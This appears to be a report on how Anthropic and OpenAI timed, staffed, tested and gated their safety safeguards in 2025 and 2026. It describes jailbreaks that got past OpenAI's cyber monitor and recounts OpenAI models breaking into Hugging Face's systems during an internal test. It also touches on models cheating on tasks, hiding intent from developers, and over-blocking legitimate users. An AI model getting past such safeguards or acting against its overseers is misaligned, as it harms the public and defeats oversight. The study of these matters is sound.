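Shops have a similar problem when they order stock before knowing how much they will sell, and developers can use the same mathematics to set a date for a safeguard. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Let T be the month in which a model reaches the capability threshold, and R the month in which the safeguard is ready. The developer doesn't know T but has a forecast of it. Each month that the safeguard is ready before the threshold is reached adds a loss of c, and each month that it is late adds a loss of d.

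Suppose the developer considers finishing slightly later than R. If the model hasn't reached the threshold by then, the delay saves money at the rate c. If it has, the delay costs money at the rate d. At the best date, the expected saving equals the expected cost:

c × P(T > R) = d × P(T ≤ R)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so

P(threshold reached by R) = c/(c + d)

If being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, d = 9c and the right-hand side is 0.1. The developer should then be ready by the date when there is a 10% chance that a model has already reached the threshold.

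Suppose the forecast for T follows a normal distribution with a mean of 12 months. The 10% point lies 1.28 standard deviations before the mean. The table shows the result for two developers who each need nine months to build the safeguard.

| Standard deviation of the forecast | Best readiness date | Latest time to start | Expected cost at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Month 6.9 | 2.1 months ago | 7.0c |
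| 2 months | Month 9.4 | 0.4 months from now | 3.5c |

Both developers expect a model to reach the threshold in a year, but the one with the less certain forecast should have started work on its safeguard two months ago. If that developer starts today, the safeguard will be ready in month 9, and there is a 23% chance that a model will reach the threshold first. The other developer has almost two weeks before it has to start.

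Halving the uncertainty also halves the expected cost, so better forecasts and tests are worth paying for. But overconfidence makes a developer more likely to be late. If it believes the standard deviation is two months when it is really four, it will aim for month 9.4 and have a 26% chance of being late, rather than the 10% it expects. OpenAI's loss record steepened suddenly in early 2026, which shows how easily a developer could make this mistake.

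The weakest part of the model is d, the monthly cost of a late safeguard. A monthly cost describes commercial delay reasonably well, because a company that holds back a finished product loses sales every month, but it doesn't describe catastrophic harm. Most months without a safeguard would probably pass without incident, and then one might bring an attack that kills a great many people. Multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by its size gives an expected monthly loss, but nobody can measure that probability. With a standard deviation of four months, the best readiness date is month 6.7 if d is 10c and month 2.7 if d is 100c. If d is 1,000c, the date has already passed. A tenfold error in the probability therefore moves the date by three or four months. Most of the victims would also be outside the company, so a developer that counted only its own losses would choose a later date than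 the public would want.

The calculation also assumes that the developer will know when a model reaches the threshold, and that a safeguard is either ready or not. Neither was true when Anthropic and OpenAI had to make such decisions in 2025 and 2026.

### Anthropic activates ASL-3 without proof

In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan for its ASL-3 protections and reported that its teams were already building them. It activated the protections seven months later, twenty months after it had defined the ASL-3 standard, so the work took at least seven months.

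The plan proved largely correct. It proposed special access for trusted users, real-time filters, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and rapid fixes when someone found a way around the protections. The system Anthropic describes in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) has all four.

To make the filters, staff first wrote a document that distinguished prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses, and uses that might be legitimate but could also help someone make a weapon. They generated artificial prompts and answers of each kind and used them to train separate language models, called classifiers. The classifiers check users' prompts and Claude's answers and block dangerous material as it appears. Anthropic aimed them mainly at universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards. Someone trying to make a weapon would need help with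 many difficult steps over a long period, so a single leaked fact, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin, matters much less.

Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls. The most unusual one limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It was not in the list Anthropic had published in October. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice. When Anthropic activated the safeguards, 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected.

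After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to activate the protections for its next, most advanced model before it knew whether that model would need them. It had judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the weapons threshold to be released without them, but it saw some improvement on related tasks and expected later models to come close to the threshold. It wanted to be ready before the rules required the protections, and it expected to need practice using them and time to fix problems. It ran an early bug bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet so that outsiders could attack the new classifiers before Anthropic relied on them to protect a more dangerous model.

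The next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic still could not determine whether it had crossed the threshold, and observed that determining this takes longer as models get closer to it. If the company had waited for an answer before it began building safeguards, it would have had to either withhold Opus 4 for months or release it with weaker protection.

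A precautionary rule changes the date that a planner needs to forecast. A safeguard is due when staff can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, which may be long before they can prove that a model has it. This earlier deadline is easier to recognize.

Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, but instead extended them to later models. In a passage of its Frontier Safety Roadmap dated February 2026, Anthropic (2026) says its most powerful models can significantly help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. The company called the evidence on biology ambiguous that same month, so the passage doesn't settle what Opus 4 could do. But it suggests that if the protections came early, they were less than a year early.

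The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The bug bounty and other tests had also found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic had worked out how to fix them. Starting early lets a company find and correct such faults while the danger is still uncertain.

### OpenAI's preparations in biology

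On 18 June 2025, OpenAI forecast in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its upcoming models would reach the High threshold in biology. It gave no date, but Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some of o3's successors to reach that threshold.

OpenAI had already put early versions of the safeguards on o3 and other models below the threshold. It used this period to improve the automated monitors and fix problems in how its staff reviewed suspicious cases. For the most sophisticated tests of the safeguards, OpenAI paired biologists with specialists in breaking AI safeguards, because most of these specialists know too little about biological risks to judge reliably whether an answer is dangerous, and most biologists have little experience exploiting a model's weaknesses.

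Within a month, on 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code for a user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry, in line with the forecast. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company says it did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The safeguards drew on more than a year of work, and a month would have been far too short to build them. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model identifies what kind of biological information it contains and determines whether the user may see it. OpenAI applied this two-step check to all of ChatGPT agent's traffic.

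While preparing, OpenAI also found a risk that its High threshold did not cover. The threshold concerns the help a model gives novices, but the experts OpenAI consulted also worried that a model could help skilled people create, modify and use known biological threats. OpenAI added protections against this before launch. A team that began work only after a worrying test result would have had less time to notice the gap.

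Precaution then became routine. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High capability in biology, and the *GPT-5-Codex System Card* extends that rating to a version of GPT-5 specialized for programming. OpenAI also gave later models this rating.

### Eight weeks from forecast to precaution in cybersecurity

Models' cybersecurity capabilities advanced faster. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% on these exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* rates that model below the High capability threshold but predicts that other models will cross it soon.

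On 10 December 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning and testing as though each new model could reach the High capability threshold. This approach is useful when forecasts are uncertain, because staff prepare safeguards for every model and don't have to predict which one will reach it.

GPT-5.2-Codex stayed below the threshold because it wasn't consistent enough. The next model in the series, GPT-5.3-Codex, came out on 5 February 2026, eight weeks after the announcement, and was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company looked at past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that an attacker needs three skills: discovering advanced weaknesses, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to repeat it or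 avoid detection. OpenAI chose a test for each skill and set an alert threshold on each test. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds.

GPT-5.3-Codex equalled GPT-5.2-Codex on the professional capture-the-flag exercises and scored slightly higher, 90% against 87%, on CVE-Bench, a set of real weaknesses in web applications. OpenAI pointed out that a model could pass every test without being able to attack a well-defended network, because the simulated networks had no active defenders. The results therefore couldn't prove that the model was High, but OpenAI could no longer rule it out.

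OpenAI describes the safeguards as the product of a months-long effort, so the work probably began before the December announcement. The company saved time by reusing the two-stage design of its biology monitor. Another reason to start early, then, is that building one monitor makes the next one faster to build, even if the danger the first was meant for is slow to arrive.

The safeguards were ready on time, but testers found many ways around them. Starting in December, outside testers attacked the reasoning monitor on earlier models. In 1,375 hours, they found six jailbreaks that worked on all six sample requests and 14 that worked on at least four. In another 2,151 hours, they found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. The jailbreak succeeded on roughly 78% of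 a set of prohibited requests when testers could try each one up to 200 times.

OpenAI judged that it could release the model despite these problems. The monitor was one of several safeguards, along with the model's training to refuse, tracking of suspicious accounts and identity checks. Someone who retries a request 200 times should be easy to spot through account tracking. Still, a plan that listed the safeguards as ready on 5 February would have hidden a good deal of unfinished work. OpenAI followed the same principle in August 2026, when it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out Critical abilities.

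### Anthropic's dated goals

A company that builds safeguards early has no urgent danger to motivate its staff. Teams have to cooperate across departments on work that may delay products and is easy to put off. Anthropic's old policy made the safeguards a condition of launch, whereas the Frontier Safety Roadmap relies on public deadlines. The table shows the main goals set between February and April 2026 and their status on 19 October, as recorded in the Roadmap and in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

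| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Complete by 2 April, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data for safety purposes | 1 April 2026 | Complete on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Complete by 8 July |
| List what an isolated research environment would need | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Broadly complete |
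| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Complete |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly complete, then dropped |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as the bug bounty's participants | 1 January 2027 | Complete on 6 October 2026 |
| Investigate cyberattacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Open |
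| Keep central records of critical development work and analyse them with AI | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Strengthen security in many areas | 1 July 2027 | Open |

This is a respectable record for eight months, but the goals differ greatly in difficulty. Choosing projects and writing a report are first steps, and Anthropic had said it was highly confident of achieving both. The jailbreak goal was a research problem. Anthropic compared its automated system with human participants on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. If the method works as well on future classifiers, it will shorten the time it takes to build and test them, which would help more than a slightly better forecast. The comparison covered only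 biological weapons, though the original goal also mentioned chemical weapons.

A developer that starts work on a safeguard years before a threat is certain may still find that it takes too long. Anthropic wanted to learn what it would take to do its work on networks cut off from the outside world, as a defence against the most capable attackers. In May it postponed the first stage by four and a half months to concentrate on its broader security improvements. By then, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, a period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had done less on physical security than it had intended.

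Anthropic kept the public version of its constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, up to date and added studies of the model's inner workings to its assessments. It also checked a sample of its training data, but sensibly stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It admitted that it had tested its own safety arguments less extensively than planned, and then retired the goal while it reconsidered what to aim for in alignment, the work of making sure that models don't cause harm of their own accord. Retiring the goal left the Roadmap with no dated goal for alignment.

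Outsiders can at least see the change, because Anthropic keeps the old wording online. Version 3.4 of its policy also requires the company to discuss missed or altered goals in its Risk Reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz finds the Roadmap mostly very high-level, though with some good details. He also objects that public goals are not commitments, and the retired goal supports that objection.

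The automated-research threshold was a more demanding test. In the Roadmap, Anthropic expected to have achieved most of its goals by the time AI could dramatically accelerate research, which it thought plausible as soon as early 2027. It announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. The central records were then due in seven weeks and the broad security improvements in more than seven months. Since the announcement partly concerned future models, the records may still be ready before those models are. The security work will probably come later than it should under the readiness model.

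### What precaution costs

Users doing legitimate work bear the most direct burden of early safeguards. In biology, OpenAI trains its public models to give general explanations and withhold detailed laboratory instructions, so a vaccine researcher gets less help than the model could provide. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers often make identical requests, so a safeguard can slow the repair of vulnerable software and make people less safe. OpenAI acknowledges that no system could prevent all misuse without severely hampering defensive work.

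OpenAI tested its cyber monitor on a deliberately difficult set of examples and published the results. The monitor caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were dangerous. For the model's answers, the corresponding figures were 88.8% and 24.1%. OpenAI had chosen to catch as much as possible and accepted that it would sometimes block low-risk work.

These figures don't show how often ordinary users have trouble, because ordinary requests are easier to classify and far fewer of them are dangerous. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 80 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones. More than nine in ten flags would be mistakes, even though the company could truthfully say that 99% of harmless requests went through.

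Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, counts dozens of false alarms reported by programmers and explains that OpenAI sent flagged requests to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. OpenAI's current rules for developers, in *Cybersecurity checks*, let it temporarily suspend access for a whole organization that doesn't identify its individual users. Both OpenAI and Anthropic try to reduce the damage by vetting people who need fewer restrictions. This helps established security firms more than students or volunteer maintainers of free software, who may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate.

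Safeguards also make products slower and more expensive to run. Anthropic expected its classifiers to need only moderate extra computing. OpenAI warns users that extra checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests can take time, and lets them retry with a faster but less capable model. These drawbacks look small beside the harm the companies want to prevent.

A less visible drawback of precaution is that it can leave a company with less evidence. Anthropic had little proof about biological risk to show governments or competitors. A company that has already activated its safeguards also has less reason to look for proof, because a long and expensive laboratory trial may not change what it does.

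Ratings become harder to interpret when companies assign them without definitive evidence. OpenAI said in its system card that it lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity. On the same day, according to Fortune (2026), Altman described it as the first model that "hits 'high'". A lawmaker who read only Altman's post would think that OpenAI had demonstrated a dangerous ability. Companies that want to use such ratings to argue for regulation need to report separately what they have shown and what they can't rule out.

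A developer that builds a safeguard as a precaution can still influence others to do the same. Anthropic reports that some other companies have adopted classifiers against biological weapons similar to its own. They did so without proof that any model had crossed the threshold, probably in part because Anthropic had shown that the safeguard was affordable.

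## People, testing time and compute

Staff can design tests and safeguards early, but they don't know how much work a new model will need until they start testing it. A model that does badly on every hard test may need little more than automated checks. One that comes close to a capability threshold may need trials with human participants, weeks of adversarial testing by specialists, and repairs to its safeguards, all shortly before a planned launch.

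### Planning for an unknown workload

A developer can keep a standing team large enough for its busiest months, but many of those people will have less urgent work the rest of the time. Suppose a full assessment occupies five people for a month, and models that need one arrive at random, averaging one a month. A team of five would be overloaded in 26% of months, when two or more models need assessment. A team of ten would be overloaded in 8% of months and a team of fifteen in 2%, though on average only five of the fifteen would be doing assessments. Real launches probably cluster more than this, because companies time their releases to compete with one another.

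A smaller team can borrow colleagues at short notice. These colleagues already know the company's systems, but their own work has to wait. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed its work on isolated networks to concentrate on broader security, which moved effort from one safety project to another.

Outside contractors bring skills that a developer lacks. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside tests covered long autonomous tasks, deception, planning of laboratory work and hacking. But a developer can't add outsiders quickly, because they need contracts, secure computers and permission to see confidential material.

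Tests also need chips. Suppose staff want each of five checkpoints to attempt 40 tasks 30 times, and each attempt takes two hours. That makes 6,000 attempts and 12,000 hours of running time. Testing takes a day if the team has enough compute to run 500 attempts at once, and ten days if it can run only 50. A developer can shorten testing by reserving more compute, but the same chips could be training the next model or serving customers.

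### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve compute for safety in July 2023. It set up a Superalignment team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, and gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over the four years. This compute was for long-term research, not tests of the next model, but both kinds of work faced the same competition for chips.

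The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was for a share of the compute already secured. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute and promises a team 20 of them. If the company uses 100 units in the first year and doubles its use each year, it will use 1,500 units in four years, and the team's 20 units will be 1.3% of that total.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never came close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike publicly supported part of this account when he resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left at the same time, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it, saying it would integrate the work into its other research. OpenAI published no figures for the compute the team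 had used, so outsiders can't calculate the shortfall.

The pledge had no yearly amounts and no outside body to check compliance. A team that must ask permission each time it needs chips doesn't really have a reserve, because the company can refuse just when other teams want them too.

### Who can demand more time and staff

Under Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources" and approves decisions to develop or deploy models. Because the officer can refuse to approve a launch, they have some power to obtain more testers or more time. But the policy has no minimum budget, number of staff or length of testing, so the officer has to judge what is sufficient.

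In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Kaplan, who was already its chief science officer. Someone that senior can move staff and chips quickly, but he also had to weigh safety testing against the research he was responsible for.

Anthropic employees who think the company is breaking its policy can report it anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't work under the officer. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right, so the firm is more likely to notice that a test was missing than that a test was rushed.

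OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend further tests before a launch, but the company's leaders make the decision. Those leaders therefore control both the launch date and whether testers get more time.

The Preparedness team, which OpenAI created in October 2023 to assess catastrophic risks, has changed leaders several times. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Madry, to other research in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in early 2025 and became head of recruiting that July. Altman advertised for a new head in December 2025 and announced in February 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. OpenAI also disbanded two related groups. It closed AGI Readiness, which advised on how well prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI, in October 2024. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, which promoted the company's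 mission among staff and the public.

A team without a settled leader is in a weaker position to argue for a delay. But these leadership changes don't prove that the work suffered. OpenAI built its biology and cybersecurity safeguards during the same period, and much of the testing may have continued under other managers.

Outsiders can't compare the three companies' safety resources. None of them regularly publishes how many people test for dangerous abilities, what share of compute goes to safety work, or how many days staff spent testing each model. In a rare exception, Anthropic stated that 5.2% of its employees worked on security in May 2025, but that work is mostly protecting systems and weights, not testing models.

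### Shorter test periods

Most of the evidence that test periods have shrunk concerns OpenAI and comes from journalists' interviews with testers and employees. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

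OpenAI's own documents show that some outside testing came late. *GPT-4o system card*, a commentary that quotes OpenAI's account of the model, reports that METR and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, assessed GPT-4o after OpenAI had released the text version. Their findings could still influence the release of its voice features, but not the text launch.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for tests that used to take months. Some testers had less than a week with o3 before its planned release. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company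 had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

METR also had relatively little time with o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more elicitation work would have produced higher scores. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), a collection of companies' answers about their safety practices, OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final release candidates. Assessors could therefore start examining the model before the last days before launch, though an early checkpoint may lack abilities that the finished model has.

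GPT-4 is an imperfect baseline for testing time because it was a large step beyond earlier models and OpenAI had to devise many of its tests from scratch, whereas testers of o3 could reuse earlier work. Better tools could largely explain a drop from six months to six weeks, but they are a less convincing explanation for a drop to under a week. That leaves testers little time to follow up a strange result, let alone find an ability that takes two months to notice.

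Public accounts of 2026 releases describe the testing more often than the number of days it took. Before GPT-5.3-Codex came out in February, outside testers spent about 3,500 hours attacking its cybersecurity monitor, with some of those hours spent on earlier models. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 9 July, that compared the model with pre-release checkpoints. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran only a preliminary evaluation with a deliberately small set of tasks. These accounts show that outside testing continued, but not whether testers now have more time than they had in 2025.

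### What automated tests can replace

OpenAI's main argument for automation is that developers now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. If specialists need four weeks to study one model and a new version appears every two weeks, they fall further behind with each release. Once staff have built an automated test, they can run it on every version, overnight if they have enough compute, and compare the scores directly. Anthropic saved weeks by automating its search for jailbreaks.

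Automation saves work on running tests but not on inventing them. When METR evaluated Mythos 5, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to provide a limit, and it solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. METR would have needed more hard tasks ready in advance, because nobody can write them in the last week before a launch.

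METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on past trends, a little additional information from Anthropic, and weaknesses it had observed in the model's work. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. A score can show that a model failed, but someone usually has to examine the work to see whether the cause was bad judgement, a broken tool or lack of time. The cause matters for a forecast because a developer might fix a broken tool in a day.

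OpenAI keeps expert-led "deep dives" partly to check that its automated tests measure the right things. This division of labour is sensible as long as the specialists have enough time. If a company shortens testing because it has automated the quick tests, and then cuts the deep dives to fit the shorter schedule, it loses its check on the automated tests.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to receive a nearly finished model for a short time just before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm during internal use, long before release. Its example is an attack that arose much earlier in development, in which OpenAI's models targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors and controls its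 models, which outsiders can't learn by testing only the model.

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI both began such programmes that autumn, on quite different terms.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
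| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research | Six people with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers during training, testing and internal use | Six people for four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date; a second study of monitoring is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
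| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Patterns inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

On 15 October, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consultancy Accenture. The six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and desks, and the company encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who assess risk, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic doesn't pay METR and can't veto its reports, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information.

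This is a clear improvement on METR's earlier terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers saw only the internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic had the right to block publication, but it did not use that right or redact anything.

Deeper access has made redaction a bigger issue. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the details could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Readers still have to take a good deal on trust, especially since METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible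 interpretations.

OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors can see some unreleased models, training checkpoints, test results and monitoring records, depending on their task. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

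Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says the nonprofit's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of the Transluce team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce receives no payment and controls what it writes, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has oversight of the company, will receive the full version of what Transluce writes, including those results.

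Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with employees matter because they reveal problems outsiders wouldn't think to look for (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't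 on an approved list. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no industry standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Gyges (2026) argues more broadly, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't take away. The last point is hard to answer while the arrangement is voluntary. METR showed that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic when it concluded that the company had plausibly crossed its research threshold by July, but it could not make Anthropic act on that conclusion.

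Embedded evaluators can ease the scheduling problem by starting work before a model is finished. At OpenAI, METR can examine checkpoints from a large RL run without waiting for a release candidate. Evaluators who already have computers and know the company's systems can also respond faster to urgent questions. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access.

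METR has also tried separating assessments from launches altogether. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single month, and it intends to repeat such assessments periodically. A fixed calendar lets evaluators plan their staffing and removes the pressure of a release date, but a model that a company starts using just after one assessment may wait months for the next.

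The new programmes do less to relieve a company's own testers. OpenAI's four assessors mostly study alignment and monitoring, so its staff still have to test whether a new model can help someone make a weapon or attack a network. Employees also have to answer the assessors' questions, prepare records and check reports for secrets. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a weakness that criminals could exploit, but it delays public warning about other problems.

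Outside reviews also take time. METR published its review of Anthropic's section on automated research on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models it covered, which is about as long as a large training run takes. Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that meets the automated-research threshold. Anthropic must send the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board, and it asks them for public comments within 30 days. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so two urgent reviews could easily need the same few people at once.

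## Gates between training, internal use and release

Test results protect people only if someone acts on them, so developers set gates, which are points where work stops until named people decide, based on stated evidence, whether it can continue. Developers can place a gate before a training run starts or continues, before staff use the model in their daily work, before selected outsiders get access, and before public release.

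### Why the early gates stood at release

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the conditions in companies' policies for halting development and deployment. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in 2023, set a separate limit for each. OpenAI would rate the risk that remained after safeguards, release a model only if it was rated "medium" or below, and stop developing it only if the rating was worse than "high". A model rated "high" therefore could not be released, but OpenAI could continue to train it and use it internally.

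OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows a similar order. It requires the full set of safeguards during development only for models that reach its Critical capability threshold. Models that reach the lower High threshold need security controls during development. If a model reaches High in hacking, it also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment.

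This made sense for the models of the time. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet cause severe harm through biology or hacking. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The main danger was malicious customers, who could misuse only what the company released.

Models that run code and use networks can do damage before any customer sees them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so it would never have reached a release gate. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and the largest reinforcement learning runs, and didn't monitor every training run in which a model used tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards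 technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge during development itself, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices meant to manage them.

### Who recommends and who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the leadership, which makes the decisions under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee. The group itself approves the threat scenarios behind each capability threshold.

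Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer more formal power than OpenAI gives its advisory group, which can only object to a launch. The officer decided jointly with the chief executive under Anthropic's 2025 policy and can still block a launch by refusing to approve it.

Google DeepMind's arrangement is harder to follow from outside, because its rule doesn't specify which council makes the final decision. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes the rule that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. The rule gives three councils as examples, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google, joined by "and/or".

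### Starting or continuing a run

OpenAI published the most detailed rules for this gate in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. The paper argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", and that this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case.

Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) treat them as arguments for deploying a system in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to decisions about development, in which it includes designing a model, training it and adding safeguards.

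A safety case is harder to make for a training run than for a release. Reviewers can examine a finished model before its release, but they have to approve a training run when the model doesn't exist yet and will change every day once the run starts. The case can't rely much on the model's good behaviour, so it has to rest mainly on the environment around the model.

The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, summarizes what OpenAI wants the documents to cover. On alignment, staff and AI agents check the training data and repair tasks that a model could pass by cheating. They also track whether the model recognizes tests and changes its behaviour. On containment, the team has to secure the sandbox (an isolated environment where the model's code runs) and the research systems underneath it, and keep attacking them to find weaknesses. On monitoring, the team needs a system that catches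 nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, with a time limit for answering each serious alert. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of everything the model does.

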